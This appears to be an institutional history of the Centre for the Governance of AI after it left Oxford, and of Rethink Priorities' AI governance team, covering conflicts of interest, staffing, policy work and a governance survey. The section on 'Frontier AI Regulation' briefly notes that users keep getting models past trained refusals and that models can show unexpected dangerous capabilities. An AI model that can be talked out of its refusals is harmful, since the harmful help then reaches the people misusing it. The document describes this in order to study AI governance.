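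Dafoe's role shrank between the announcement and the relaunch. In June the plan was for him to co-lead the nonprofit, and Bergal understood that the other leader would be Garfinkel. In October he became president, advising GovAI and working on some of its research, while Garfinkel led it as acting director. By then Dafoe was head of DeepMind's team for long-term AI strategy and governance, so he may have been too busy. GovAI may also have wanted more distance between its management and DeepMind after the objections described below. It gave neither reason in public.

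GovAI immediately advertised for a chief of staff to take over many of the "crucial responsibilities" that sat with Garfinkel as director. The sponsor's trustees had legal authority over him, and GovAI had its own advisory board, made up of Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord and Helen Toner. The board's advice was not yet binding, so Garfinkel could ignore its recommendations, though GovAI later promised to follow them.

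GovAI kept its mission, and its main research activities were "largely the same". The October plans still included the conference and prizes from the summer's application, but as additions to the research. All five FHI colleagues whose involvement had depended on the university's approval also appeared in the plans: Garfinkel as acting director, Ord on the advisory board, Carlier as head of strategy, le Roux in charge of operations, and Toby Shevlane as a research fellow who would join soon.

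GovAI also stayed at the same address. Its old host, FHI, had moved during the pandemic to Trajan House, an office building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with GovAI's new sponsor, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The legal separation still had small practical effects. Ough mentions a nap room in the building that university employees were not allowed to use. Garfinkel was still a university employee, so presumably he could not use it, though most of his staff could.

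More importantly, his FHI post could help GovAI recruit. Bergal thought GovAI had recruited talented people who would have been less keen to join an institution without academic ties, and she worried that the nonprofit would lose some of Oxford's prestige. She hoped GovAI's reputation would make up for it, especially as there were still AI governance researchers at FHI. As long as Garfinkel led both groups, GovAI could hire through its sponsor and still offer newcomers a fairly close connection to Oxford. This lasted only as long as FHI, which was already losing people.

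### The conflict of interest

The university's refusal had prevented a DeepMind employee from running an Oxford centre on AI governance. By leaving, GovAI kept Dafoe but then had to deal with the conflict of interest itself.

A commenter, ofer, raised the problem under GovAI's announcement, before the relaunch. Alphabet owns DeepMind, and regulation of AI companies can affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included questions about when the state should intervene in AI development and what legal tools it could use to control the companies. ofer asked how a co-leader employed by DeepMind would influence that part of the agenda, and saw a severe conflict of interest in anything that GovAI "does (or avoids doing)" about regulation.

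ofer had also claimed that Alphabet was legally obliged to maximise its share price, and withdrew this in January 2022 as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong". The objection doesn't depend on it. Dafoe's salary, his colleagues and his prospects were now at DeepMind, and that would be enough to create a conflict even if Alphabet's directors could ignore the share price completely.

Anderljung replied that the issue was important and that GovAI would continue to do research on regulation. He described GovAI's earlier policy work as "(small c) conservative", in that it had seldom praised particular companies or taken a view on whether there should be more or less regulation. He linked to seven publications as examples, including GovAI's papers on the windfall clause and on the US government's powers over AI. GovAI hadn't decided how to manage conflicts of interest, he wrote, but he expected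 three safeguards. None of industry, policy or academia would have a majority on the board. Dafoe would share the leadership with others. Anybody with a clear conflict over a job candidate or a piece of research, such as a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved, would stay out of the decision.

He added that most of GovAI's collaborators would have other employers and that GovAI wouldn't manage them closely. This limits how much any leader of GovAI could influence their work. It also means Dafoe's conflict was unlikely to be the only one, since GovAI had just said that some of its members worked at companies.

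The appeal to GovAI's record is the weakest part of this reply. GovAI was cautious before Dafoe had any job at DeepMind, so nobody could fairly blame DeepMind for that. But ofer was worried about what GovAI might avoid doing, and a habit of not judging whether companies need more regulation doesn't ease that worry. If DeepMind's interests did start to influence GovAI, the result might look just like the conservative work that Anderljung described. Anderljung also wrote that policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI and that some people at GovAI wanted to do more work useful to them, so the old caution was going to be harder to keep up.

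GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy when it relaunched, and Anderljung invited comments on it, particularly from ofer. A later version, written after the sponsor had renamed itself Effective Ventures, applies to affiliates as well as staff. GovAI asks anyone with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision. Those with a strong conflict must also withhold their opinions and any other input that could bias the result. Garfinkel makes the final decision within GovAI.

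These are sensible rules for the cases that Anderljung had in mind. If GovAI were deciding whether to publish a ranking with DeepMind near the bottom, Dafoe would have to leave the decision to others and say nothing about it. His silence would matter because a founder's opinion can carry weight with his former staff even when he has no vote. But the policy includes no procedure for deciding how strong a conflict is, and the people concerned are "asked" to withdraw, so a good deal depends on their own judgement and Garfinkel's.

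GovAI's policy on funding came close to what ofer wanted. The first version ruled out money from "private companies" for the time being. ofer asked whether this included companies listed on the stock exchange, and the later version uses the clearer phrase "for-profit organisations". ofer had also suggested making the ban permanent, because even the hope of future funding can influence an organisation, and requiring the whole board to approve any funder from outside effective altruism. GovAI adopted neither suggestion. It kept the word "currently" and a general promise to refuse donations it believed might compromise its work.

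ofer had praised GovAI for naming its funders and hoped that it would make this a policy. In January 2022, under GovAI's annual report, ofer asked about an unfamiliar donor in the list of thanks. GovAI answered that the donor preferred to be anonymous, which the original grant letter had not mentioned, and removed the name. It confirmed that the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry. That fact matters most for this conflict, but readers had to take GovAI's word for it.

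The policy has the least effect on the choice of research topics. Withdrawing from a decision only helps once there is a decision to make, and a junior researcher who doesn't want to annoy the organisation's founder might never propose a study of DeepMind's safety practices. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened at GovAI, though it would be hard to find if it had. Dafoe's involvement also had an advantage, because people who design rules for AI companies need to know how those companies work, and he was in a good position to tell them.

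Moving Dafoe from co-leader to adviser probably did more to meet the objection than the written rules, since it took him out of daily management. But the later version of the policy lists him as chair of the advisory board, whose recommendations GovAI had promised to follow and which was going to become its board of trustees. The board met Anderljung's test in that only one of its five members, Dafoe, worked for a leading AI developer, although Toner and McCauley were on OpenAI's board when GovAI relaunched. GovAI has since listed Dafoe on its staff page as an affiliate, while the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes him as a member of GovAI's board. Under the 2021 arrangement, Garfinkel would decide what GovAI published about companies like DeepMind, and once GovAI became independent he would answer to a board that included a DeepMind employee.

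## Late 2021 to early 2024: the Centre's staff, output and audience outside Oxford

GovAI expected that leaving Oxford would let it hire more freely and do more for policymakers. Its annual reports show its progress by early 2024, although GovAI changed what it counted from year to year.

### Staff and publications, year by year

In 2020, its last full year at Oxford, GovAI had 9 core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. By its own count, it produced 2 major reports, 15 academic publications and 5 op-eds or blog posts that year. By May 2024 it had 25 people, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). The 25 include operations staff and researchers on one-year visits, so the figure isn't directly comparable to the 9 core researchers in 2020.

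The count of papers and reports in the table below includes everything that GovAI listed among its own research publications, even if most of the authors worked elsewhere, but leaves out its separate lists of work by affiliates. A blank cell doesn't mean zero, and the figures for 2022 come from sources other than GovAI's *Annual Report 2022*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | January 2023 to March 2024 |
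|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | 9 | 10 in October (whole core team) | | 8 in May 2024 |
| One-year research scholars | | | | 9 in May 2024 |
| Operations and support staff | | | | 8 in May 2024 |
| Affiliates | 21 | 18 in October | | No figure given |
| Seasonal fellows | | | 12 | 24 in 2023 |
| Papers and reports | 17 | 24 | | 37 |
| Op-eds and blog posts | 5 | 3 | | 15 |
| Submissions and advice to governments | 1 | None listed | 3 by August | 7 |
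| Webinars, seminars and workshops | 8 | 4 | | No figure given |

The number of core researchers hardly changed. Of the eight whom GovAI listed in May 2024, three had their main jobs elsewhere: Robert Trager at Oxford, Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia, and Lennart Heim, who had left GovAI for RAND, a large US research organisation. The other five were permanent researchers, including the director and the head of policy. GovAI grew by adding other people, especially the scholars, who also did research.

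Research output was already rising before GovAI left. The list for 2021 has 24 papers and reports, up from 17, though three had appeared in the 2020 list as forthcoming, so 21 were new. GovAI relaunched only at the end of October, so most of that year's work must have started at Oxford. The 37 publications in the last column cover fifteen months, or about 30 a year. This is a large increase on 2020, but output seems to have risen steadily rather than jumped after GovAI left.

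Such totals also don't show how much of each paper was GovAI's work. OpenAI researchers led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, one of the 17 publications from 2020. Of its 59 contributing authors, three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. GovAI kept listing collaborations of this kind after it left Oxford, so the comparison between years is fair, but the total of 37 includes papers that GovAI's staff did not write by themselves.

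GovAI's sponsor, Effective Ventures (EV), published higher figures in its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), which credits GovAI with about 53 publications, reports and working papers in 2023, plus 35 opinion articles, advisory comments and blogs. GovAI's own lists contain 37 and 22 respectively, although they cover three more months. EV may have included work by affiliates or fellows, but it didn't explain how it counted. The lower figures are safer because GovAI names every title.

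According to the same accounts, citations of GovAI's research rose from under 1,350 in 2022 to just under 1,800 in 2023. Papers take time to gather citations, so part of this increase probably came from work done in the Oxford years.

The subjects of the papers changed more clearly than their number. The lists for 2020 and 2021 include several papers on war, coercion and reputation, which Allan Dafoe studied before he turned to AI. The list for 2023 and early 2024 has none of these, but includes papers on how an AI company should design an ethics board, why it needs internal auditors, and what governments could do with their influence over computer chips. Dafoe's move to DeepMind must explain some of this change, but GovAI had also decided to write for a different reader.

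### New kinds of job

GovAI's plans at its relaunch included a chief of staff, and Georg Arndt took the post. FHI had also employed administrators, including Arndt as a project manager, but GovAI could now create a senior administrative job for its own needs and fill it without going through the Faculty of Philosophy. By spring 2024 it also had a head of operations, an executive assistant for the director, and a recruitment specialist. GovAI said the recruitment specialist had made its hiring rounds substantially more efficient and reduced the strain on everybody else. At Oxford, GovAI had relied on FHI's overworked operations team and the Faculty for this work.

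Staff no longer had to be in Oxford. Markus Anderljung led GovAI's policy work from the San Francisco Bay Area, and in 2022 he told potential recruits that they could work there, in Oxford or remotely. The Faculty, which criticised FHI's staff for travelling without risk assessments, would probably have been less flexible.

The research scholars, who held one-year visiting positions, had the most varied backgrounds. GovAI hosted 13 of them between the start of 2023 and spring 2024. Ben Clifford had founded a start-up and run sales teams, and his degree was a bachelor's in philosophy. Claire Dennis had been a US diplomat. Oliver Ritchie had advised ministers at the British Treasury on subjects including tax reform and corruption. GovAI's hiring was now much freer than FHI's had been at one time, when, according to Sandberg's history of the institute, it could not hire anybody without a conventional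 academic background.

Oxford had not ruled out such posts altogether. FHI had already run its own programme giving promising early-career researchers time and a salary, and had won a grant for it even during the hiring freeze. After leaving Oxford, GovAI could choose such researchers itself and do so every year without negotiating an exception.

Heim's career shows how quickly GovAI could now promote someone. He joined through its Winter Fellowship "with limited experience", became a research scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years was advising policymakers on computing hardware. He then left for RAND. Anne le Roux, who had helped to set up the nonprofit, and Emma Bluemke, who had managed its research, both went to the AI company Anthropic. GovAI could hire quickly, but so could its competitors, some of which were companies it hoped to advise.

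The fellowships grew fastest. Bluemke had built the programme from a cohort of four with very little structure. GovAI hosted 12 fellows in 2022 and 24 in 2023, for three months each, and expected 37 in 2024. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) again gives a different figure, 30 fellows for the 2023 financial year, perhaps because EV's year ends in June.

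The applications suggest that a shortage of places had held the programme back. In 2019, more than 250 people applied for GovAI's five places, or about 50 for each. In 2023 there were 670 applicants for 24 places, according to GovAI (2025), or about 28 for each. The number of places had grown faster than the number of applicants. If public interest in AI alone had driven the expansion, competition for places should have increased, as it did later. The comparison is imperfect because GovAI also had more money in 2023, and a team still at Oxford might have received some of that money too.

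According to GovAI, one member of the first group of scholars was leading a team at Demos, a British think tank, another was heading a major area of work at RAND, and a third had founded an organisation for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers. It said former fellows had joined the UK AI Safety Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Now Institute, a think tank. GovAI chose these examples and did not say how many fellows found such jobs. People who win a competitive fellowship might well have found good jobs without it.

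### What GovAI credited to leaving

In its report for 2021, GovAI said that leaving Oxford had given it more flexibility and that "as a result" it would explore doing more to build up the field and develop policy. It also thought it might be well placed to connect research with policy. It announced seminars for spring 2022, with guests including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and its first conference for that autumn.

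This was a forecast, but the fellowships and the policy work did both expand afterwards. GovAI didn't repeat the point in its report for 2023. There it attributed its growing contact with governments mainly to policymakers' sudden interest, and called 2023 "the moment we had spent years preparing for". Both explanations can be true, but GovAI credited leaving its host only in the first.

Before it left Oxford, GovAI hoped for "much lower administrative overhead" as a nonprofit, but it is difficult to confirm that it achieved this. In 2023 it spent $3.9 million, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors and $1.1 million on overheads. Overheads were more than a quarter of its spending, which doesn't sound low. But GovAI published no comparable figure for its time at Oxford, and in 2021 it may have been thinking more of paperwork and delay than of money. It also had to pay for services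 that the university used to supply.

Leaving Oxford made Open Philanthropy's money easier for GovAI to spend, but GovAI was still just as vulnerable to losing that one donor's support. After its December 2021 grant, Open Philanthropy gave another $1.5 million for general support. In spring 2024 GovAI expected a further commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years. Its other large donors in 2023 were the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, while small donors gave just over $100,000 in total. GovAI planned to hire a full-time fundraiser because it considered a wider range of supporters important for its resilience.

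### The Policy Team

GovAI announced its Policy Team on the EA Forum on 1 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. GovAI had therefore decided to work more closely on policy before most politicians took much interest in AI.

The Policy Team had three members. Anderljung led it, Heim specialised in computing hardware, and Jonas Schuett, a lawyer, specialised in how companies govern themselves. In its announcement, GovAI said the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years". It expected the work to be most relevant to those companies and to the governments of the US, the UK and the EU. The team was meant to advise people in power on what to do, whereas Dafoe's 2018 research agenda had mostly set out topics for other researchers to study.

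It planned to concentrate on a few subjects at a time and began with three:

- **Compute governance** is policy that acts on the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. The team asked whether governments could use computing power to monitor what AI systems can do, to restrict access to them, or to pick out the risky ones for closer scrutiny.
- **Corporate governance** covers how the leading AI companies manage risk. The team wanted to learn from other industries and to work out how a board of directors can properly oversee a company's managers.
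- **AI regulation** covers which present-day rules would help most with the risks of more advanced systems. One question was whether lawmakers should regulate foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build many products.

The announcement also described several ways of moving from a broad concern to a recommendation. The team might start from a desirable result, such as an effective international treaty, and work backwards to what a government would have to do first. It might take a possible event, such as the US government investing in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme, and ask how to prepare for it. Or it might assess proposals others had already made, such as admitting more highly skilled immigrants to the US and the UK.

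GovAI expected to spend only part of its time on advice and advocacy and to "lean heavily on other actors" for the rest. It therefore remained a research team rather than a lobbying operation, which was prudent for a small group under a sponsor with charitable status and suited people who had come from a university.

The policy work had started before the announcement. In spring 2022 Anderljung and Schuett went on loan for a few months to the Brexit Opportunities Unit, part of the British Cabinet Office, to think about AI regulation. Between May and August GovAI responded to two official American consultations, on a framework for managing AI risks and on a planned national computing resource for AI researchers, and to an official British review of the country's computing needs. Anderljung expected to respond to the British government's paper on AI regulation as well. He admitted that GovAI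 would struggle to build expertise in every area the paper covered, because the government wanted existing regulators, such as those for finance, communications and data protection, to handle AI separately.

Judging by their titles, at least 17 of GovAI's 37 publications from 2023 and early 2024 were on its three subjects: eight on computing power, six on how companies manage risk, and three on regulation. For one of the papers on risk management, GovAI surveyed leading experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what the companies should do to make advanced AI safe. It found "remarkably high levels of agreement" on a range of measures. A survey like this was useful to officials because it showed which safety measures the companies' own experts would find hard to oppose.

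### GovAI and governments in 2023

GovAI listed one submission or other piece of advice for 2020 and seven for January 2023 to March 2024. The seven include a response to the British computing review, which GovAI had already answered by August 2022, so it seems to have counted that response late.

The number of these submissions is weak evidence of influence, however good their content may be. At least five of the seven answered requests for comment, where GovAI would have been one of many respondents. The clearest exception was Korinek's written statement for a US Senate forum on AI and the workforce. He was a professor at the University of Virginia, not a GovAI employee, so the Senate's interest in him can't have depended much on GovAI's legal status.

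GovAI lent staff to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology while the government was preparing the first global AI Safety Summit and setting up its AI Safety Institute. These secondments are more informative than documents, because giving a researcher a desk and real work is a larger commitment for a department than accepting a document. GovAI also wrote memos for British officials, published its own ideas on what the summit should achieve, and spoke at the event. Ben Garfinkel and Anderljung met policymakers in Washington, and in January 2024 GovAI joined a consortium for the US government's new AI Safety Institute.

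GovAI's researchers had already spoken to legislators in Washington and Brussels while GovAI was part of Oxford's philosophy faculty. After it left, they worked with officials more often and on more immediate questions, and GovAI employed people whose main job was this work. GovAI wanted a larger presence in the US. In spring 2024 it still had no policy researchers in Washington and hoped to hire one or two.

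GovAI said that negotiators had referred to its report *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* in the final talks on the EU's AI Act, and that the report was the basis for a forthcoming one by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It did not link to any document that would let readers check either claim.

In a paper, Janet Egan and Heim proposed "know-your-customer" rules, which would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. GovAI wrote that the US government was now exploring such measures and linked to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice dates from January 2021, well before the paper, so Egan and Heim can't have given the government the idea, though they may have helped officials work out the details.

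### An example: *Frontier AI Regulation*

In July 2023 Anderljung and 23 co-authors published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper on whether and how governments should regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models. GovAI described it as one of the earliest and most thorough treatments of the case for such regulation. The paper illustrates what GovAI had become, because it combined two of the Policy Team's subjects and addressed governments directly.

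The argument starts from three difficulties. The first is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A company may train a model to write software and discover later that it is also good at breaking into computers. A regulator who looks only at the product's intended use would miss this, and the company might miss it too.

Even when a developer knows about a danger, it is difficult to prevent people from misusing a model once it is in use. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals.

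The last difficulty is that capabilities spread. Other people may steal a model, copy its methods or download it if the developer has published it. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty car.

If all this is right, a government that waits for harm will often act too late, and the best time to act is while a few developers still control the model. The paper accepted voluntary action by companies as an important first step, but argued that governments would have to step in to create standards and make sure companies followed them.

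"Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. Experts and officials would need a process for setting safety standards. Developers would have to register and report on their work, so that regulators could see what they were building. Governments would need a way to enforce the standards, and the paper considered several options, including a supervisory authority with enforcement powers and a licensing system, under which a company would need permission to develop or release a frontier model.

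The paper also suggested a first set of standards. A developer would assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine how it behaves, and take the results into account when deciding whether and how to release it. After release, the developer would monitor for new information about what the model could do and how people used it, and respond to it.

Licensing is the most contentious of these ideas. Applying for a licence costs money, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up or a university laboratory. The leading companies might even welcome a rule that kept others out. This worry is harder to dismiss because the authors include Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. They also include academics such as Korinek and Trager, who had no AI company to protect. A rule for frontier models alone would also not affect most developers.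 The objection still has force, because the authors were asking governments to trust a system that could benefit some of their employers.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with open-source AI. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't monitor how people use it or withdraw it later, so a strict version of the standards could make publication impossible. GovAI's separate report on open-sourcing, which covered this more fully, accepted that open source had historically brought substantial net benefits but argued that some models in the near future might be too dangerous to publish.

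In 2024 Anderljung himself co-wrote a paper on the limits of the approach. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, as GovAI summarised it, warned that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls hamper beneficial uses along with harmful ones. It recommended that society also prepare to avoid, withstand and repair the harm. This weakens the case for relying on regulation of frontier models alone, but not the case for having some.

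GovAI reported that *Frontier AI Regulation* had been cited in expert testimony to both houses of the US Congress and in an international scientific report on AI safety, and it linked to all three documents. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist, gave the Senate testimony the month the paper came out, and Samuel Hammond gave the House testimony in December 2023.

These citations show that the paper quickly reached people whom legislators wanted to hear, but not that any government adopted its proposals. Two of the three documents are testimony from invited witnesses, and the third is a summary of research by scientists. The documents are not entirely independent of one another, because Bengio also chaired the scientific report. That report was not entirely independent of GovAI either, since Clifford, a GovAI research scholar, was its project manager. GovAI added, correctly, that frontier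 AI regulation was now receiving considerable attention from major governments, but it didn't claim that the paper was the cause.

GovAI's departure from Oxford contributed to the paper, because the new organisation created the Policy Team, which gave Anderljung and Schuett the time and the brief to write it. But GovAI had found many of the people it needed while it was still at Oxford. At least seven of the 24 authors, including O'Keefe, Brundage and Jade Leung, already appear in its report for 2020 as researchers, visitors or affiliates.

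### Effective Ventures after FTX

GovAI's new host, EV, was soon in much more public trouble than the old one. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had given money to effective altruism projects, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. At the time, EV held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or bodies connected with it. One of EV's trustees was the chief executive of FTX's foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to a fund the foundation had created.

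EV reported the matter to the Charity Commission on 19 November, and the Commission opened a formal inquiry a month later. According to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), EV set the FTX money aside, kept the two trustees out of decisions about the bankruptcy, and later returned about $4.2 million in a settlement. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry. In May 2024 the Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity after the collapse.

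The Commission was more critical of how EV had run itself beforehand. Until October 2022 new trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts of interest. EV had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and it didn't regularly follow or review its financial policies as its income grew. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) shows the British charity's income rising from £18.6 million to £55.7 million in the year that GovAI joined. When the inquiry ended, Effective Ventures (2024) accurately emphasised that the Commission had found no wrongdoing, but these were serious weaknesses in an organisation that held other people's research budgets.

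GovAI doesn't seem to have relied on funding from FTX, whose collapse could otherwise have hurt it. GovAI's governance page listed five main institutional funders, and its EA Forum entry lists its main grants up to July 2022. Neither list includes FTX. Effective Ventures disclosed that four of the funds it managed were in deficit by June 2023, but these belonged to a fellowship for young people, a magazine, accommodation in Oxford and a smaller project, not to GovAI.

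Tighter supervision was a more likely problem. In early 2023 EV formally set out which powers its board delegated to the head of each project. It also strengthened its financial controls so that every project would have enough money to close in an orderly way if its funding stopped. Both measures presumably applied to GovAI and may have meant more paperwork for Garfinkel and his staff.

Two of GovAI's five advisers were also EV trustees, Tasha McCauley until March 2024 and Toby Ord until July 2022. At Oxford, GovAI had no comparable link with the Faculty that controlled its hiring. The overlap with EV's board may have made EV's authority easier to accept, but it also meant that some of GovAI's advisers were responsible for supervising its sponsor.

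Neither GovAI's report for 2023 nor EV's descriptions of GovAI's work in those years mentions any harm to GovAI from the collapse or the inquiry, and the Commission doesn't mention GovAI. These omissions are weak evidence that GovAI was unharmed, since its report for 2020 had also left out the hiring freeze at Oxford. GovAI's hiring is better evidence. While the inquiry was open, from December 2022 to May 2024, GovAI doubled the number of its fellows, recruited new scholars and added several permanent staff, which would have been impossible if its sponsor had frozen recruitment, as the Faculty did. If EV's troubles harmed GovAI, they probably did so by taking up time and damaging its reputation, but no source shows by how much.

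In November 2023 EV's trustees decided to turn all its sponsored projects into independent organisations, after which they expected EV to wind down. They said this would best serve the charity's purposes and didn't name FTX as the reason, but a year of inquiry and settlement talks probably played a part.

GovAI had always described the sponsorship as temporary and already intended to become an independent charity, but EV's decision meant it could no longer put this off. GovAI expected the move to take significant staff time, but thought independence would make it easier to build a presence in other countries and deepen its relationships with partners. The sponsorship ended on 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) and the previous year's accounts. GovAI had spent about three years under EV and reported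 that the separation caused "no disruptions to our programs".

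## 2021 to 2023: how Rethink Priorities' AI team became a separate think tank

### A team with a client

In July 2021, three months before GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy gave RP a $612,185 contract to study AI governance, explaining that the research might inform its own grantmaking on AI policy. RP's work on AI therefore started with a client that wanted to know where to give money, whereas GovAI had started with a political scientist and a list of research questions.

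RP set up the AIGS team towards the end of 2021. RP wrote in its review of 2022 that "key stakeholders" in the EA community had asked it to start teams on AI governance and on global health. Open Philanthropy was presumably one of them. In 2021 RP had 28 staff and a budget of $2.1 million, and its most established work was on animals. Like the AIGS team, RP had started inside another organization. Davis and Wildeford founded it with $12,500 of their own money, as a six-month experiment under Rethink Charity, and it became independent only in 2020.

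In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,728,319 over two years to expand the AI research. It later added $154,801, mainly for work on security features in computer hardware. Together with the contract, the two grants came to about $3.5 million from a single funder.

The AIGS team belonged to RP's department for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. The department grew from 3 people at the start of 2022 to 19 that November, with 12 in the AIGS team and 7 in a General Longtermism team. At Oxford, GovAI had taken two years to grow from five core researchers to nine. RP's growth looks faster partly because its figures include temporary fellows and contractors, but RP could also hire without a university faculty's approval. Across the whole charity, it filled 32 jobs in 2022 from a few thousand applications.

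The General Longtermism team had worked largely with FTX's foundation to find very large projects to fund, and had to find a new purpose when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The AIGS team had Open Philanthropy's two-year grant, so the collapse probably hurt it much less.

Michael Aird led the AIGS team with Amanda El-Dakhakhni. He had been a teacher and a stand-up comedian before doing research, some of it at FHI. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a podcast interview released in June 2023, he called his team's work "pretty disparate". Ben Cottier studied how quickly advances in large language models spread between developers. Abi Olvera was building a database of AI policies that the US government might adopt, and Aird found it strange that nobody had done this before. Members of the team also organised a retreat for about 35 researchers and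 practitioners, advised Epoch, and worked with GovAI on a platform for sharing documents within the field that were too sensitive to publish.

### The survey on intermediate goals

The team's best-documented early project was the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. Muehlhauser, who had handled the 2021 contract for Open Philanthropy, had written around that time that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from advanced AI. A funder with that problem needs goals more specific than reducing risk. The survey illustrated the idea with an example from global health. Developing a cheaper malaria vaccine is a narrower goal than saving lives, but a broader one than carrying out a particular project. Rethink Priorities wanted to know which goals of that size were worth pursuing in AI governance.

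In October and November 2022, RP sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to think knew the subject well, and 107 replied. Aird believed that they had spent several hours on it on average. He described them as people who worked on existential risk from AI (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) or at least knew a lot about it. He also estimated that only about 100 people in the world were working on the governance side of this risk, so the survey had reached a large part of the field and hardly anyone outside it.

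RP gave the respondents 53 goals. For each, it asked them to imagine Open Philanthropy spending $5 million a year on it for at least five years. They then rated how excited or worried they would be, from minus three to three, and how likely more research or debate was to change their minds. RP also asked about the size of the risk, when transformative AI would arrive, and each respondent's "theory of victory", a high-level plan by which humanity might get through the development of such AI safely.

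Aird explained how he would use the answers. A researcher starts with several theories of victory, decides how much weight each deserves, and then works out which intermediate goals each requires and which actions would achieve those goals. One theory might be an international regime that monitors AI development and enforces limits on it, and another might be a US-led coalition that does much the same without a treaty. Both require some way of knowing where the most powerful AI chips are, so research on tracking chips is attractive even to somebody who can't decide between them.

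Other actions help one plan but may damage another. When the US restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it strengthened the position of a US-led coalition but also raised tensions that could make a treaty harder to reach, though Aird allowed that it might instead give the US more leverage to get one. RP hadn't asked respondents to rate the goals separately under each theory of victory, so readers had to work out for themselves how the goals related to each theory.

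On average, respondents were most enthusiastic about these goals:

- better security and monitoring of very large clusters of AI chips around the world
- a stronger belief among people at leading AI companies in democracies that advanced AI poses massive threats
- more US or British government spending on security features in AI chips
- better coordination among the leading AI companies
- a lower risk of conflict between great powers

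They disliked the idea of more government spending on AI research and development in general. RP had expected this. It had included some goals it thought were bad because a few people were already pursuing them, and it wanted to be able to show those people that most of their colleagues disagreed.

The ranking was less firm than it looks. The standard deviation of respondents' ratings for a goal was typically 1.3 points, on a scale six points long. Aird called this an "okay amount of consensus", but thought that many respondents would happily swap the goal in first place with the one in twelfth. The typical respondent was fairly open to changing their mind. The wording of the question also matters. Aird pointed out that respondents were rating what a careful funder would do with the money, and that many of them probably thought other people could do a lot of harm pursuing the same goals.

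That wording suited the client, Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned the survey. Muehlhauser had helped develop it, and RP thought the results could be "quite influential" for Open Philanthropy's grants. RP hoped policymakers and AI companies would use the results too, but Aird and his co-author Max Räuker left out the findings when they announced the survey on 17 March 2023 under their forum names (MichaelA and MaxRa, 2023). Readers had to request access to an online folder and follow rules about sharing its contents.

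One commenter asked why. Aird replied in July that he had approved every request, generally within a day, and that he had now opened the folder to anyone with the link. His view of the risks had changed, and so many people had requested access that the folder had reached its limit for individual permissions. The number of requests suggests that the survey was popular within the field, but for its first four months, an official who had never heard of RP would have had to ask a stranger for access.

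By then parts of the survey were out of date, because respondents had answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a comment on the copy that Rethink Priorities posted to LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, Aird warned that later readers might notice "odd omissions". He still recommended it as a second-level introduction to the field, and two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. In April 2023 Muehlhauser published *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, in which he recalled his earlier doubts, wrote that much had changed, and listed policies that he now tentatively favoured. He had presumably seen the survey's results, but nothing shows how much they influenced him.

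### RP's case for a host with many causes

In 2022, RP was a charity known for its work on shrimps, but it was also hiring experts on AI chips. It worked on several causes because its leaders didn't know which mattered most, and they expected each extra researcher in any one field to add less than the last. They also thought that a lot of resources couldn't move between causes. For example, somebody who gives money to help farmed animals won't necessarily give it to AI governance instead, and an entomologist can't easily become an expert on export controls. RP concluded that doing good research on several causes could be easier than working out which one to specialise in.

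RP also argued that its teams helped one another. It told donors that a team inside RP had much better access to shared resources, staff, funding and "productive oversight" than the same team would have alone. Its researchers could ask colleagues from other disciplines for help. A good reputation or a useful contact in one field might create opportunities in another, and an organisation with experience in several fields could change direction later if its priorities turned out to be wrong.

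This last advantage protects RP and its donors more than it protects the AI team. If AI governance had turned out to be a poor use of money, RP would have continued its other work, but its AI researchers would have had to retrain or leave.

The shared services were more useful to the team itself. At the end of 2022 RP had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff in operations and communications and 40.5 in research. An independent organisation of a dozen people would have had to hire or buy its own recruitment, payroll, accounting and events support. RP's leaders put the chance that a lack of operations capacity would hold back their growth at about 2 percent if RP stayed the same size, and about 8 percent even if it more than doubled in two years. They worried more about a shortage of good managers, which they gave a 10 to 35 percent chance of holding back growth. These were guesses in a document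 that asked for donations, but RP had plainly made administrative capacity a priority, while at FHI it was among the first things to run out.

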